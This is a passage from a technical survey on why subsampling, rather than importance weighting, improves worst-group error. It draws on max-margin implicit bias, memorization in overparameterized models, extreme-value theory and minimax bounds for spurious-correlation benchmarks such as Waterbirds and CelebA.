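where $t$ is the number of steps and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The proof uses the exponential tail of the loss. As the parameters grow, $e^{-m}$ shrinks much faster for examples with large margins, so eventually only those with the smallest margins (the support vectors) contribute to the gradient.

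The maximum-margin classifier depends on where the examples are, not on how much each one counts. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a short argument for this in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. A weight of 3 is the same as three copies of an example, and copies don't change which boundary is furthest from the data. The argument also applies to JTT, whose second stage copies examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) treat weighted losses formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Discarding an example can change the maximum-margin classifier, but only if that example was a support vector.

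The theorem doesn't imply that weights stop working within a realistic training run. Because the parameters grow with $\log t$, $\theta$ in the example above is between 10 and 20 after a million steps, depending on the step size, and the weight of 100 still moves the boundary by 0.1 to 0.2. Getting $\theta$ to 50 would take around $10^{20}$ steps. We therefore need experiments to find out how fast the effect of weights fades in real networks.

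### Class weights in neural networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each. They used 17 class weightings, from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights had a clear effect on how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the two. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights but different random seeds. (The 82% is slightly flattering, since Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting.)

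They also tested subsampling by removing images from one class before training. The network then predicted the larger class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. They therefore suggested that subsampling might be an alternative to weighting for deep networks if the training set is large enough.

Several of their results limit how far we can apply this to the experiments on group balancing:

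- The fade is slow. When they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained on the text datasets for at most seven epochs, so RWG's weights should still have been working there.
- An L2 penalty, which penalizes large parameters, preserved part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the theory, since only the L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing.
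- In a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside the network, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalization, the effect disappeared. Byrd and Lipton had no firm explanation for this. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization too, so the weights could last longer in the image experiments than the linear theory suggests.

Their weights were also for classes. None of the tasks involved a spurious attribute.

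### Larger models and worst-group error

In their 2020 paper on overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues studied the same problem with groups, upweighting the loss by group and varying the size of the model. For CelebA, they used a ten-layer residual network and made it up to 96 times as wide. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As the networks got wider, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose to more than 60%, while the average test error improved.

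The Waterbirds experiment used logistic regression on random projections of features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, with between 1 and 10,000 projections. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, reached with 90 projections and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. No model that fitted all the training data had a worst-group test error below 42.4%.

In the paper's appendix, plain ERM had a worst-group error of about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA, whatever the size of the model. So weighting helped the small models a great deal, but the large models were about as bad with it as without it. We would expect this if the effect of the weights had faded. The CelebA networks trained for only 50 epochs, with batch normalization and the usual small L2 penalty, and neither was enough to prevent it.

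Sagawa and colleagues looked for the cause using the synthetic data, on which large models leveled off at a worst-group error of about 55%. Each input has 100 core features, whose mean is the label, and 100 spurious features, whose mean is the spurious attribute. The core features are much noisier, with a variance of 100 compared with 1. The large models fitted both the majority and minority groups in training, but otherwise did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise centered on zero, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones.

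Two properties of the data controlled how much harm model size did. One is the majority fraction $p_{\text{maj}}$, the share of training examples for which the attribute matches the label. The other is the spurious-core information ratio,

$$r_{s:c} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

which is high when the spurious features are less noisy than the core features. With 90% of the examples in the majority groups, small models beat large ones only when this ratio was at least 1. A higher majority fraction hurt models of every size, while a higher ratio hurt the large ones and made little difference to the small ones. Overparameterization was harmful only when both were high enough. Real datasets add other influences, and LaBonte and colleagues later found that larger pretrained models can do better on the worst group if the classes are suitably balanced.

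### The memorization argument

Sagawa and colleagues argue that a model large enough to fit every training example tends to use the spurious features and memorize the examples they get wrong. It could use the core features the same way, but it would then have more examples to memorize. The paper makes this argument precise in a linear model with one core feature (the label plus noise), one spurious feature (the attribute plus noise) and $N$ noise features that carry no information about either the label or the attribute.

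When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal. Memorizing an example here means adding $\alpha$ times its noise vector to the parameters. This changes the output for that example by about $\alpha\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, where $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the squared length of the noise vector, and hardly changes the output for any other. Giving an example a margin of $c$ this way requires $\alpha = c/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ and adds $c^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the squared norm of the parameters. The total increase in squared norm is therefore proportional to the number of examples memorized, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one that fits all the data with the smallest norm.

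A classifier that uses the spurious feature gets the majority groups right without memorizing anything, and has to memorize the $n_{\text{min}}$ minority examples. One that uses the core feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all $n$ examples, since the core feature is noisy in every group. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some classifier of the first kind and every classifier of the second kind satisfy, respectively,

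$$\|\theta_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|\theta_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

with positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$. If the minority groups are small enough, using the spurious feature gives the smaller norm. For instance, with $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} = 1$, the core feature has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples. If majority examples outnumber minority examples by 2,000 to 1, the spurious feature is misleading for only 0.05% of them.

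The theorem covers every classifier that fits the data, including those that mix the two features. It assumes a ratio of majority to minority examples of at least 2,000 to 1, at least 100 minority examples, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} \ge 1$, a spurious feature with very little noise, and a limit on $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. If $N$ is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. With no noise features and unlimited data at the same ratio, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4.

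The benchmarks don't come close to meeting these conditions, which imply at least 200,000 majority examples. In Waterbirds, majority examples outnumber minority examples by only 19 to 1. The simulations show the same pattern at 9 to 1, so the conditions probably come from the proof technique and aren't necessary for the effect. The assumption that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature is a more serious limitation. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, the core feature in real data might be perfectly reliable but too complex for the model to learn easily, and their theorem doesn't cover that case.

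The memorization argument may also explain why the weights stopped helping on CelebA within 50 epochs, when the linear theory predicts such a slow fade. The largest group there is 52 times the size of the smallest, and a relative weight of 52 demands an extra margin of about 4. A large model can provide this by memorizing the same few blond men a bit more strongly, without changing how it classifies anyone else. A small model can't do that, so it has to find features that work for blond men in general. (This is an inference from the two results, and none of these papers tested it directly.)

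### Training large models on less than 5% of the data

Subsampling changes the majority fraction itself. When the groups are equal in size, the spurious feature is wrong for half of the examples, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorize that half. Using the core feature then requires less memorization.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on group-balanced subsets with less than 5% of the images in CelebA and Waterbirds. When trained on these subsets, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on both datasets. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data, reweighted. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

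However, the subsampled network made more than twice as many mistakes overall on CelebA as the best large ERM network, which had an average error of 4.6%. Some of that increase is probably unavoidable for any classifier that stops using gender, because gender helps predict hair color on average. The small weighted network's average error was just as high, which suggests that discarding data is not the main reason for the increase.

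In these experiments, practitioners could benefit from a large model or from all of the data, but not both. Sagawa and colleagues left open the problem of finding a method that could use both.

### Regularization keeps the weights working

If the weights fade because the parameters grow, then limiting that growth should preserve their effect. In the one-dimensional example, an L2 penalty that holds $\theta$ at 5 keeps the boundary near 0.46 indefinitely. Stopping early, before $\theta$ gets large, has a similar effect.

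Sagawa and colleagues checked this by raising the L2 coefficient to 0.1, so that even the large models no longer fitted all the training data. The worst-group error of the large weighted models fell substantially on all three datasets, though a small model was still best on CelebA and the synthetic data. They also varied the coefficient from $10^{-9}$ to 100 for logistic regression with 10,000 projections. The weighted models did well on the worst group only at fairly high values, while the subsampled models did reasonably well at most values.

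Group DRO has the same weakness, although its weights adapt during training. The largest of four group losses is at least their average and at most four times their average. So the group DRO loss and the RWG loss differ by a factor of at most 4, which amounts to a shift of at most $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ in the margin. Once the margins are much larger than that, the two objectives favor the same boundary.

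In the original group DRO paper from 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that with standard regularization, group DRO had the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM on CelebA (41.1%) and nearly the same on MultiNLI (66.4% compared with 65.7%). When they raised the L2 coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA, group DRO reached 86.7%. With early stopping, it reached 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, where a stronger L2 penalty had not helped.

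Sagawa and colleagues conclude from this that group DRO does no better than ERM without strong regularization, but their Waterbirds results don't quite support that. With standard settings, group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, although both fitted the training data perfectly. Strong regularization added another 8 points to group DRO's result. Group DRO may have had an advantage without it because the path a network takes to zero training loss affects which features it learns.

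Strong L2 regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 41.1% to 37.8%. A model that can't fit all the training data loses accuracy on the groups with the least weight in the loss, which under ERM are the minority groups. So regularization and weighting have to be used together.

### The ablation by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured how much each of their seven methods depends on regularization by repeating model selection with only the runs that used the lowest weight decay ($10^{-4}$) and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. They reported the drop, and we calculated the last three columns from it.

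| Method | Tuned | Drop | Weakly regularized | Lead over ERM, tuned | Lead over ERM, weakly regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 9.4 | 64.1 | | |
| JTT | 74.1 | 9.9 | 64.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| RWY | 76.2 | 6.5 | 69.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| SUBY | 69.6 | 8.5 | 61.1 | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| RWG | 78.4 | 12.0 | 66.4 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| SUBG | 78.8 | 1.5 | 77.3 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 10.3 | 70.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

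SUBG loses 1.5 points, while RWG loses 12 and group DRO loses 10.3. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues take this as support for the theory that reweighting loses its effect without regularization. The evidence is strong for SUBG, which goes from a near tie with RWG and group DRO to a lead of at least 7 points over every other method.

The drops are weaker evidence that the weights' effect fades than they appear, because ERM uses no weights and still drops by 9.4 points. Most of RWG's drop therefore seems to come from something that affects every method trained on the full data. Fading should reduce a method's lead over ERM. RWG's lead does fall by about half, but group DRO's hardly changes and RWY's doubles. Some of this could be noise. Weight decay had five possible values, so the restriction leaves only about ten of the 50 random combinations for each method and dataset. Training on CelebA and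 the text datasets may also have ended too soon for the weights' effect to fade completely.

SUBY is a useful control because it discards data without removing the correlation between class and attribute. It still drops by 8.5 points, so discarding data alone doesn't protect a model. The maximum-margin classifier for the remaining examples can rely on the attribute. SUBG removes the correlation, which fits the memorization argument.

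In the training curves for several datasets, the worst-group accuracy of RWY, RWG and group DRO peaked early and then declined. SUBG's stayed fairly level, most visibly over the 360 epochs on Waterbirds. RWG's best run on Waterbirds ended after 3 epochs and used the highest weight decay in the search, while SUBG's ended after 175 epochs and used a weight decay a hundred times lower. Among each method's five best runs, the typical weight decay was lower for SUBG than for RWG on all four datasets.

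The most practical difference between RWG and SUBG is probably their sensitivity to tuning. RWG can match SUBG, but only with the right stopping point and penalty. A poor choice of either hurts SUBG much less.

### Is early-stopped upsampling a form of subsampling?

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues offer another explanation for why the two methods tie after tuning. They argue that RWG with early stopping amounts to subsampling the majority groups, because training ends before the method has drawn all of their examples. In their example, CelebA, the share of majority-group examples drawn after three epochs is about 83%, not 44%, as noted earlier.

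We applied their formula to the largest group in each dataset, at the epoch where the best RWG run stopped. The next table compares the results with the share of that group that SUBG keeps.

| Dataset | Epochs in best RWG run | Share of largest group seen by RWG | Share of largest group kept by SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.0 | 64% | 1.6% |
| CelebA | 6.2 | 97% | 1.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2.0 | 64% | 2.3% |
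| CivilComments | 3.0 | 74% | 8.6% |

In every case, RWG trains on most of the largest group, and on between 9 and 50 times as much of it as SUBG does. RWG also repeats some examples far more than others. In the best Waterbirds run, it drew each waterbird on land about 64 times and each landbird on land about once, while SUBG used every image in its subsample about 175 times.

Early stopping therefore isn't comparable to subsampling in how much data the model uses. The linear theory better explains why early stopping helps, since the example weights still matter while the parameters are small. Early in training, the network also hasn't had time to memorize the minority examples, however often it has seen them. Under either explanation, tuned RWG and tuned SUBG happen to reach similar accuracy through different mechanisms.

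### Losses with heavier tails

The proof that the effect of the weights fades relies on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. A follow-up, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), examines which other tails lead to the maximum-margin classifier.

 Wang and colleagues used this dependence to argue that weighting was never the problem. They replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that for margins above a threshold $\beta$ the loss is

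$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\left(m - (\beta - 1)\right)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a large margin, a weighted loss is roughly $w/m = 1/(m/w)$. The weight now divides the margin instead of subtracting from it, so its effect grows along with the parameters. They proved that on separable data the direction of $\theta$ tends to

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\left(y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i\right)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{such that } y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i > 0 \text{ for all } i$$

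which depends on the weights. In the one-dimensional example, a weight of 100 with $\alpha = 1$ gives a boundary that tends to about 0.64, where the logistic loss would bring it back to 0.

They also compared test errors in a setting with two classes, far more dimensions than examples, and $\tau$ times as many training examples in one class as in the other. On a balanced test set, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. With the polynomial loss and a weight close to $\tau^3$ on the smaller class, the error goes to zero as the sample grows. For a 10 to 1 imbalance, that weight is about 1,000, while the usual weight of $\tau$ would be 10. The polynomial loss without weights did badly in their simulations, so both the loss and the weights are necessary.

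In experiments with neural networks on CelebA and an imbalanced version of the image dataset CIFAR-10, the weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy (the logistic loss for any number of classes) by up to 9 points of test accuracy. This is good evidence that the loss function causes the fading and that the effect of weights can last. However, the error bounds cover class imbalance but not spurious attributes. The method also requires some of the tuning that balancing avoids, since users have to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and how far to exaggerate the weights.

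Another common remedy for imbalance is a loss that adds a fixed amount to each class's output. Wang and colleagues note that, without regularization or early stopping, these losses are ineffective too. This follows from the first formula in this section, where a weight is equivalent to a fixed shift. Multiplying the outputs by a class-dependent factor, however, does change the final boundary.

### With unlimited data

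The difference between discarding and weighting also disappears with enough data. Both methods give every group the same weight and differ only in how many examples they use to estimate each group's loss. As the dataset grows, both estimates approach the expected loss on new examples from that group. In the limit, the two methods minimize the same function, so they have the same best classifier and the same worst-group accuracy.

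*Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) compares subsampling and loss upweighting from this point of view, for training that refits only a network's last layer. It analyzes the distribution of that layer's input features rather than a particular sample, and also covers mixing, which trains on blends of two examples.

This doesn't contradict the results on overparameterized models. A model of fixed size can't memorize an unlimited number of noisy examples, so with enough of them the data are no longer separable, the parameters stop growing, and the weights keep their effect. Weights lose their effect when the model is large relative to the data, as deep networks on these benchmarks usually are. Refitting a last layer with a few thousand parameters on a large dataset is closer to the unlimited case, so the choice between discarding and weighting should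 matter less there. With limited data, subsampling also gives a noisier estimate of the loss in each large group, which is a disadvantage when weighting works.

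## Two theories of how less data can lower worst-group error

Statistical learning theory usually treats discarded data as a loss. Its standard tool is the probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, which limits how often a classifier can be wrong on new examples if it fits all of its training examples. In the simplest case, training chooses from a finite set $H$ of classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ that fits all $n$ training examples then satisfies

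$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{\log|H| + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Subsampling Waterbirds from 4,795 images to 224 makes this bound about 21 times larger. We can also apply the bound to each group separately, with $n_g$ in place of $n$. The bound for waterbirds on land then depends only on their 56 images, so discarding other images doesn't change it. Neither version gives a reason to expect worst-group accuracy to improve.

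Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain why bounds of this kind can't help. These bounds cover every classifier that fits the training data, and removing examples only adds classifiers to that set, so the worst one can't improve. But on separable data, gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin classifier rather than the worst one, and the maximum-margin classifier can improve when examples are removed. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask instead whether any method could do much better than subsampling with the same data.

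### A boundary set by the most extreme examples

With a single feature, the maximum-margin boundary depends only on the two nearest examples of opposite classes. Their positions depend on sample size, because the largest of many random draws tends to exceed the largest of a few.

Suppose the large class has 10,000 examples from a normal distribution with mean $-4$ and variance 1, and the small class has 100 examples from one with mean $+4$ and the same variance. By symmetry, the best boundary for the worse-off class is at 0. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws is about 3.85 on average, and the largest of 100 is about 2.51. The large class therefore extends to about $-4 + 3.85 = -0.15$ and the small class to about $4 - 2.51 = 1.49$. The boundary is halfway between them:

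$$\frac{-0.15 + 1.49}{2} = \frac{3.85 - 2.51}{2} = 0.67$$

The boundary has moved 0.67 towards the small class. A new example from that class falls on the wrong side with probability 0.043%, about fourteen times the 0.0032% for a boundary at 0.

The shifted boundary suits the training mix fairly well. If 99% of new examples also came from the large class, the boundary with the fewest mistakes would be at $\log(100)/8 \approx 0.58$, close to the maximum-margin boundary. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, use the same kind of example to show that the small class has a high error rate even if we know both distributions exactly. They treat balancing as a change of target, from the distribution that produced the data to one with equal classes. This explains part of the puzzle, since the usual bounds assume that training and test examples come from the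 same distribution.

If we subsample the large class to 100 examples, both classes extend equally far on average, so the boundary is centered on 0. It still varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.30, because it equals half the difference between two independent maxima. A boundary 0.3 away from 0 gives the worse-off class 3.4 times the minimum error. Subsampling usually brings the boundary closer to 0 than the full data would, but by a rough approximation, it moves the boundary farther away in about one dataset in ten.

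This example suggests that discarding 9,900 examples is wasteful. Only about 60 of the 10,000 lie more than 2.51 above their class mean. Removing those would also center the boundary, which would fluctuate less than with subsampling. If extreme examples are the whole explanation, removing the few majority examples closest to the other class should work about as well as subsampling.

### When the tails matter

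Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a general version for distributions whose largest value keeps growing with the sample size, which include the normal and exponential distributions. They define $U(n)$ as the value that a single draw exceeds with probability $1/n$. Let $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ be the class sizes, and let $b_{\text{full}}$ and $b_{\text{sub}}$ be the boundaries from the full and subsampled data. For large samples, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

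$$b_{\text{full}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(U(n_{\text{maj}}) - U(n_{\text{min}})\big)(1-\lambda), \qquad |b_{\text{sub}}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\big(U(n_{\text{maj}}) - U(n_{\text{min}})\big)$$

where $\lambda$ measures the random variation of the maxima relative to the systematic difference between them. For normal data, it is roughly $\log(3/\delta)/\log(n_{\text{maj}}/n_{\text{min}})$, so the theorem is only useful when the imbalance is severe. In the example above, with $\delta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.83. The theorem then guarantees only that the full-data boundary is at least 0.12 from zero and the subsampled one at most 0.58, which doesn't show that subsampling is better.

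For normal data, the shift is approximately $\frac{\log(n_{\text{maj}}/n_{\text{min}})}{2\sqrt{2\log n_{\text{min}}}}$. It grows with the logarithm of the imbalance and shrinks very slowly as both classes grow in proportion.

The data must also remain separable, so the theorems assume that the distance between the class means grows with $U(n_{\text{maj}})$. If the means stayed at $\pm 4$ with 1,000,000 examples in one class and 10,000 in the other, the large class would extend to about 0.86 and the small class to about 0.15. The classes would then overlap, and no maximum-margin classifier would exist.

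Subsampling has less of an advantage when the distributions are bounded. Suppose each class is uniform on an interval of length 1, and the two intervals touch at 0. Ten thousand draws come closer to the end of their interval than a hundred do, but the difference is at most about 0.01. The full-data boundary is on average about $1/(2n_{\text{min}})$ from zero, which is 0.005 here. The subsampled boundary has no systematic shift but fluctuates more, so its average distance from zero is the same. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the full data gives the better boundary with at least some fixed positive probability, however large the samples are. This rules out the result they prove for normal data, that subsampling nearly always gives the better boundary.

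(The abstract attributes the benefit of subsampling to "heavy tails". In the usual terminology the normal distribution has light tails, and the theorems don't cover truly heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto.)

### From classes to groups

Unequal group sizes tilt the decision boundary instead of shifting it as unequal class sizes do. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider two classes of equal size, each with a majority and a minority group. The group with label $y = \pm 1$ and attribute $a = \pm 1$ has mean $y\mu + a\psi$, where the vector $\mu$ points along the core feature and $\psi$ along the spurious one. All four groups have the same shape around their means. The classifier with the best worst-group accuracy uses only the core feature.

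To see why training on the full data doesn't find it, take a classifier with weight $\alpha$ on the core feature and $\beta$ on the spurious one, where $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. Let $R(n)$ be the distance from a group's mean to the furthest of its $n$ examples in the direction of the boundary. The margin is then approximately the smaller of

$$\alpha\|\mu\| + \beta\|\psi\| - R(n_{\text{maj}}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha\|\mu\| - \beta\|\psi\| - R(n_{\text{min}})$$

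where the first expression is for the majority groups and the second for the minority groups. At $\beta = 0$, the majority groups have the smaller margin, because $R(n_{\text{maj}})$ is larger. A little weight on the spurious feature moves them away from the boundary and brings the minority groups closer, which increases the overall margin. Training therefore uses the spurious feature, even though the core feature alone separates the data. With equal group sizes, any $\beta$ above zero reduces the margin, so the best choice is $\beta = 0$.

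The theorem for groups states that if

$$R(n_{\text{maj}}) - R(n_{\text{min}}) \;\ge\; 2\|\psi\|$$

plus small terms for random variation, then training on the full data converges to the classifier we would get without any minority examples. Its weights are proportional to $\|\mu\|$ and $\|\psi\|$. Subsampling then has a lower worst-group error with high probability. If the difference on the left becomes negligible compared with $\|\psi\|$, as it does for bounded distributions, the full data leads to the core-feature classifier anyway.

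The condition is restrictive. With 10,000 and 100 examples per group and normal noise, the left side is about 1.34, so $\|\psi\|$ can be at most 0.67. With $\|\mu\| = 5$ and $\|\psi\| = 0.5$, the classifier has a weight of only 0.10 on the spurious feature, and worst-group error is about 1.5 times the minimum. For $\|\psi\| = 2$, which violates the condition, the two expressions above suggest a weight of 0.34 and an error about 90 times the minimum. For $\|\psi\| = 5$, the weight falls back to 0.13, because relying on such a strong attribute would put the minority examples on the wrong side. So in this model, an attribute of intermediate strength is the most harmful.

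Chaudhuri and colleagues extend the results to more dimensions by adding directions that contain only noise. The conclusions still hold if the furthest examples lie at a predictable distance in every direction at once. Normal data meet this condition when the number of dimensions is fixed and there are enough examples. The condition fails when noise dimensions outnumber examples, as in the memorization argument of Sagawa and colleagues. The high-dimensional theorem for classes also needs extreme imbalance. Its example with normal data sets $n_{\text{min}} = \log n_{\text{maj}}$, or about 9 minority examples for 10,000 majority examples.

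### The tests on Waterbirds and CelebA

To test whether any of this applies to neural networks, Chaudhuri and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset, froze its features, and trained a new linear layer on either the full data or a group-balanced subsample. They did this with all 2,048 features and again with only the first four principal components, which explain about 99% of the variance. The table gives accuracy in percent.

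| Dataset | Features | Full data, average | Full data, worst group | Subsampled, average | Subsampled, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All 2,048 | 89 | 63 | 93 | 88 |
| Waterbirds | Four components | 88 | 66 | 94 | 89 |
| CelebA | All 2,048 | 95 | 36 | 91 | 83 |
| CelebA | Four components | 95 | 40 | 90 | 83 |

Subsampling helps about as much with four features as with 2,048. A linear layer with four inputs can't memorize individual images, so the failure doesn't require memorization in the last layer. However, the frozen features come from a network that was trained on the imbalanced data, and it may have memorized some of the images in its earlier layers.

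The evidence for the extreme-value mechanism is weaker. Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted each group along the main components and found that the distributions have tails and don't look uniform. That makes the mechanism possible, but the accuracies in the table don't favor it, because nearly any explanation of why subsampling helps would predict them. A better test would be to remove only the extreme majority examples, as suggested above.

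The errors are also much larger than the theory predicts. For unequal classes, it predicts an error between about $1/n_{\text{maj}}$ and $1/n_{\text{min}}$ with the full data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 examples, so the error should be below 2%, but the worst-group error is 37%. Something else must account for most of that error, such as new images from a group differing from the memorized training images. Margins also predicted group accuracy poorly in later measurements on retrained last layers. I think the theory correctly explains how extra data can do harm, but this is probably not the main reason subsampling works on these benchmarks.

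### Minority examples as the limit

Chatterji and colleagues don't assume a linear classifier, separable data or any particular way of training. They measure excess risk, which is how much more often a classifier errs than the best possible one would, on test data with equal shares from the majority and minority groups. The minimax excess risk is what remains when we choose the best possible algorithm and then face the worst distribution for it within some class:

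$$\inf_{\mathcal{A}}\;\sup_{(P_{\text{maj}},\,P_{\text{min}})}\;\text{ExcessRisk}\big[\mathcal{A};(P_{\text{maj}},P_{\text{min}})\big]$$

A lower bound on this quantity applies to every method, including group DRO and JTT.

They begin with label shift, where the groups are the two classes and one has more training examples. There is a single feature between 0 and 1, and each class has a density that changes gradually (by at most $|x - x'|$ between two points $x$ and $x'$). The minimax excess risk is then at least

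$$\frac{1}{600\; n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}}$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of examples in the smaller class. The number in the larger class doesn't appear. To halve the bound, we need eight times as many minority examples.

Majority examples don't help here because the best prediction at $x$ is whichever class has the higher density there. Even if we had infinitely many landbirds and knew their density exactly, we would still have to compare it with the density of waterbirds, which we can estimate only from waterbird examples. Uncertainty in that estimate makes the comparison uncertain too.

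The argument is a little different when the groups differ in their inputs. In this setting, each group has its own distribution of $x$, but the probability of a label given $x$ is the same in both and changes gradually. The value of majority examples depends on the overlap $\tau$, defined as 1 minus the total variation distance between the two input distributions. It is 0 if the groups never share an input and 1 if their distributions are identical. The lower bound becomes

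$$\frac{1}{200\,\big((2-\tau)\,n_{\text{min}} + \tau\, n_{\text{maj}}\big)^{1/3}}$$

If the majority group lies between 0 and 0.5 and the minority group between 0.5 and 1, then $\tau = 0$ and $n_{\text{maj}}$ disappears from the bound, because labels in the left half give very little information about the right half. With more overlap, majority examples help, but the cube root limits how much. With 6,200 majority and 100 minority examples, roughly the Waterbirds ratio, an overlap of 10% lowers the bound by a factor of 1.6, and complete overlap lowers it by a factor of 3.2.

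The constants make these bounds useless as numerical predictions. For 100 minority examples, the label-shift bound is less than 0.04 percentage points. It is useful for showing how the error changes with $n_{\text{min}}$ and for judging whether subsampling can match that rate.

### Why subsampling matches the bound

Chatterji and colleagues use a simple classifier to prove that less data can lower worst-group error. They discard majority examples until $n_{\text{min}}$ remain, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bins, and predict the more common label in each bin.

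This classifier has two sources of error. Each bin contains about $2n_{\text{min}}/K$ examples, so random variation adds an error on the order of $\sqrt{K/n_{\text{min}}}$. The correct answer can also change within a bin, which adds an error on the order of $1/K$. More bins reduce the second error but increase the first. The two are equal when $K = n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$, and the excess risk is then at most

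$$\frac{C}{n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $C$. With 1,000 examples from each group, this means ten bins of about 200 examples each.

For label shift, the upper and lower bounds have the same rate, so no method can beat subsampling by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The same is true for groups if the overlap $\tau$ is much smaller than $n_{\text{min}}/n_{\text{maj}}$. With higher overlap, the ratio between the bounds grows as $(\tau\, n_{\text{maj}}/n_{\text{min}} + 2)^{1/3}$, so a method that uses the majority data better might improve on subsampling by more than a constant factor.

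Under the theory, two methods are equivalent if their excess risk falls at the same rate as the data grow, but a constant factor between them can still matter in practice. For example, one method might have an excess risk of 6% when the other has 12%.

The theorems cover only one feature, although Chatterji and colleagues consider them easy to extend to more. The same argument with bins in $d$ dimensions gives a rate of $n_{\text{min}}^{-1/(d+2)}$. With ten features, halving the error would take 4,096 times as many minority examples. Deep networks learn from images much faster than this, so photographs must have a lot of structure that the worst-case distributions lack.

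### Adding cats or dogs

Chatterji and colleagues also checked whether real networks depend on minority examples the way the theory predicts. Their two-class task, built from CIFAR-10, started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. They used 80% of these for training and the rest for validation, then added training images in three ways: only dogs, only cats, or five cats for every dog. The test set had 1,000 images of each class. They trained convolutional networks with an importance-weighted loss and early stopping, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

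Adding only dogs raised test accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cats had little or no effect and sometimes reduced accuracy. Extra dogs also make the classes more balanced, which could explain the gain. The mixed additions help rule this out, because accuracy still improved when the imbalance stayed at 5 to 1. Adding both cats and dogs gave accuracy less than 2 points higher than adding the same number of dogs alone. The pattern was similar with three other losses, including the one used in group DRO.

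This supports the claim that minority examples are the bottleneck. It doesn't show that subsampling is as good as the alternatives, because none of these networks was trained on subsampled data. The task has unequal classes but no spurious attribute, so it tests only the label-shift half of the theory.

For a direct comparison, Chatterji and colleagues cite the results of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues and add two datasets with unequal classes. Subsampling was 3.2 points behind the best method on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 and 6.4 behind on an imbalanced CIFAR-100. (Both subsampling scores come from an entry labeled "CB RS", apparently for class-balanced resampling, so they may not involve discarding data at all.)

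### Methods that could do better

The two theories are compatible because they compare subsampling with different things. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare it with a maximum-margin classifier trained on all the data. Reweighting doesn't change the maximum-margin boundary, so their results also apply to reweighting if training continues for long enough. They don't apply under early stopping or strong regularization, which keep the classifier from reaching that boundary.

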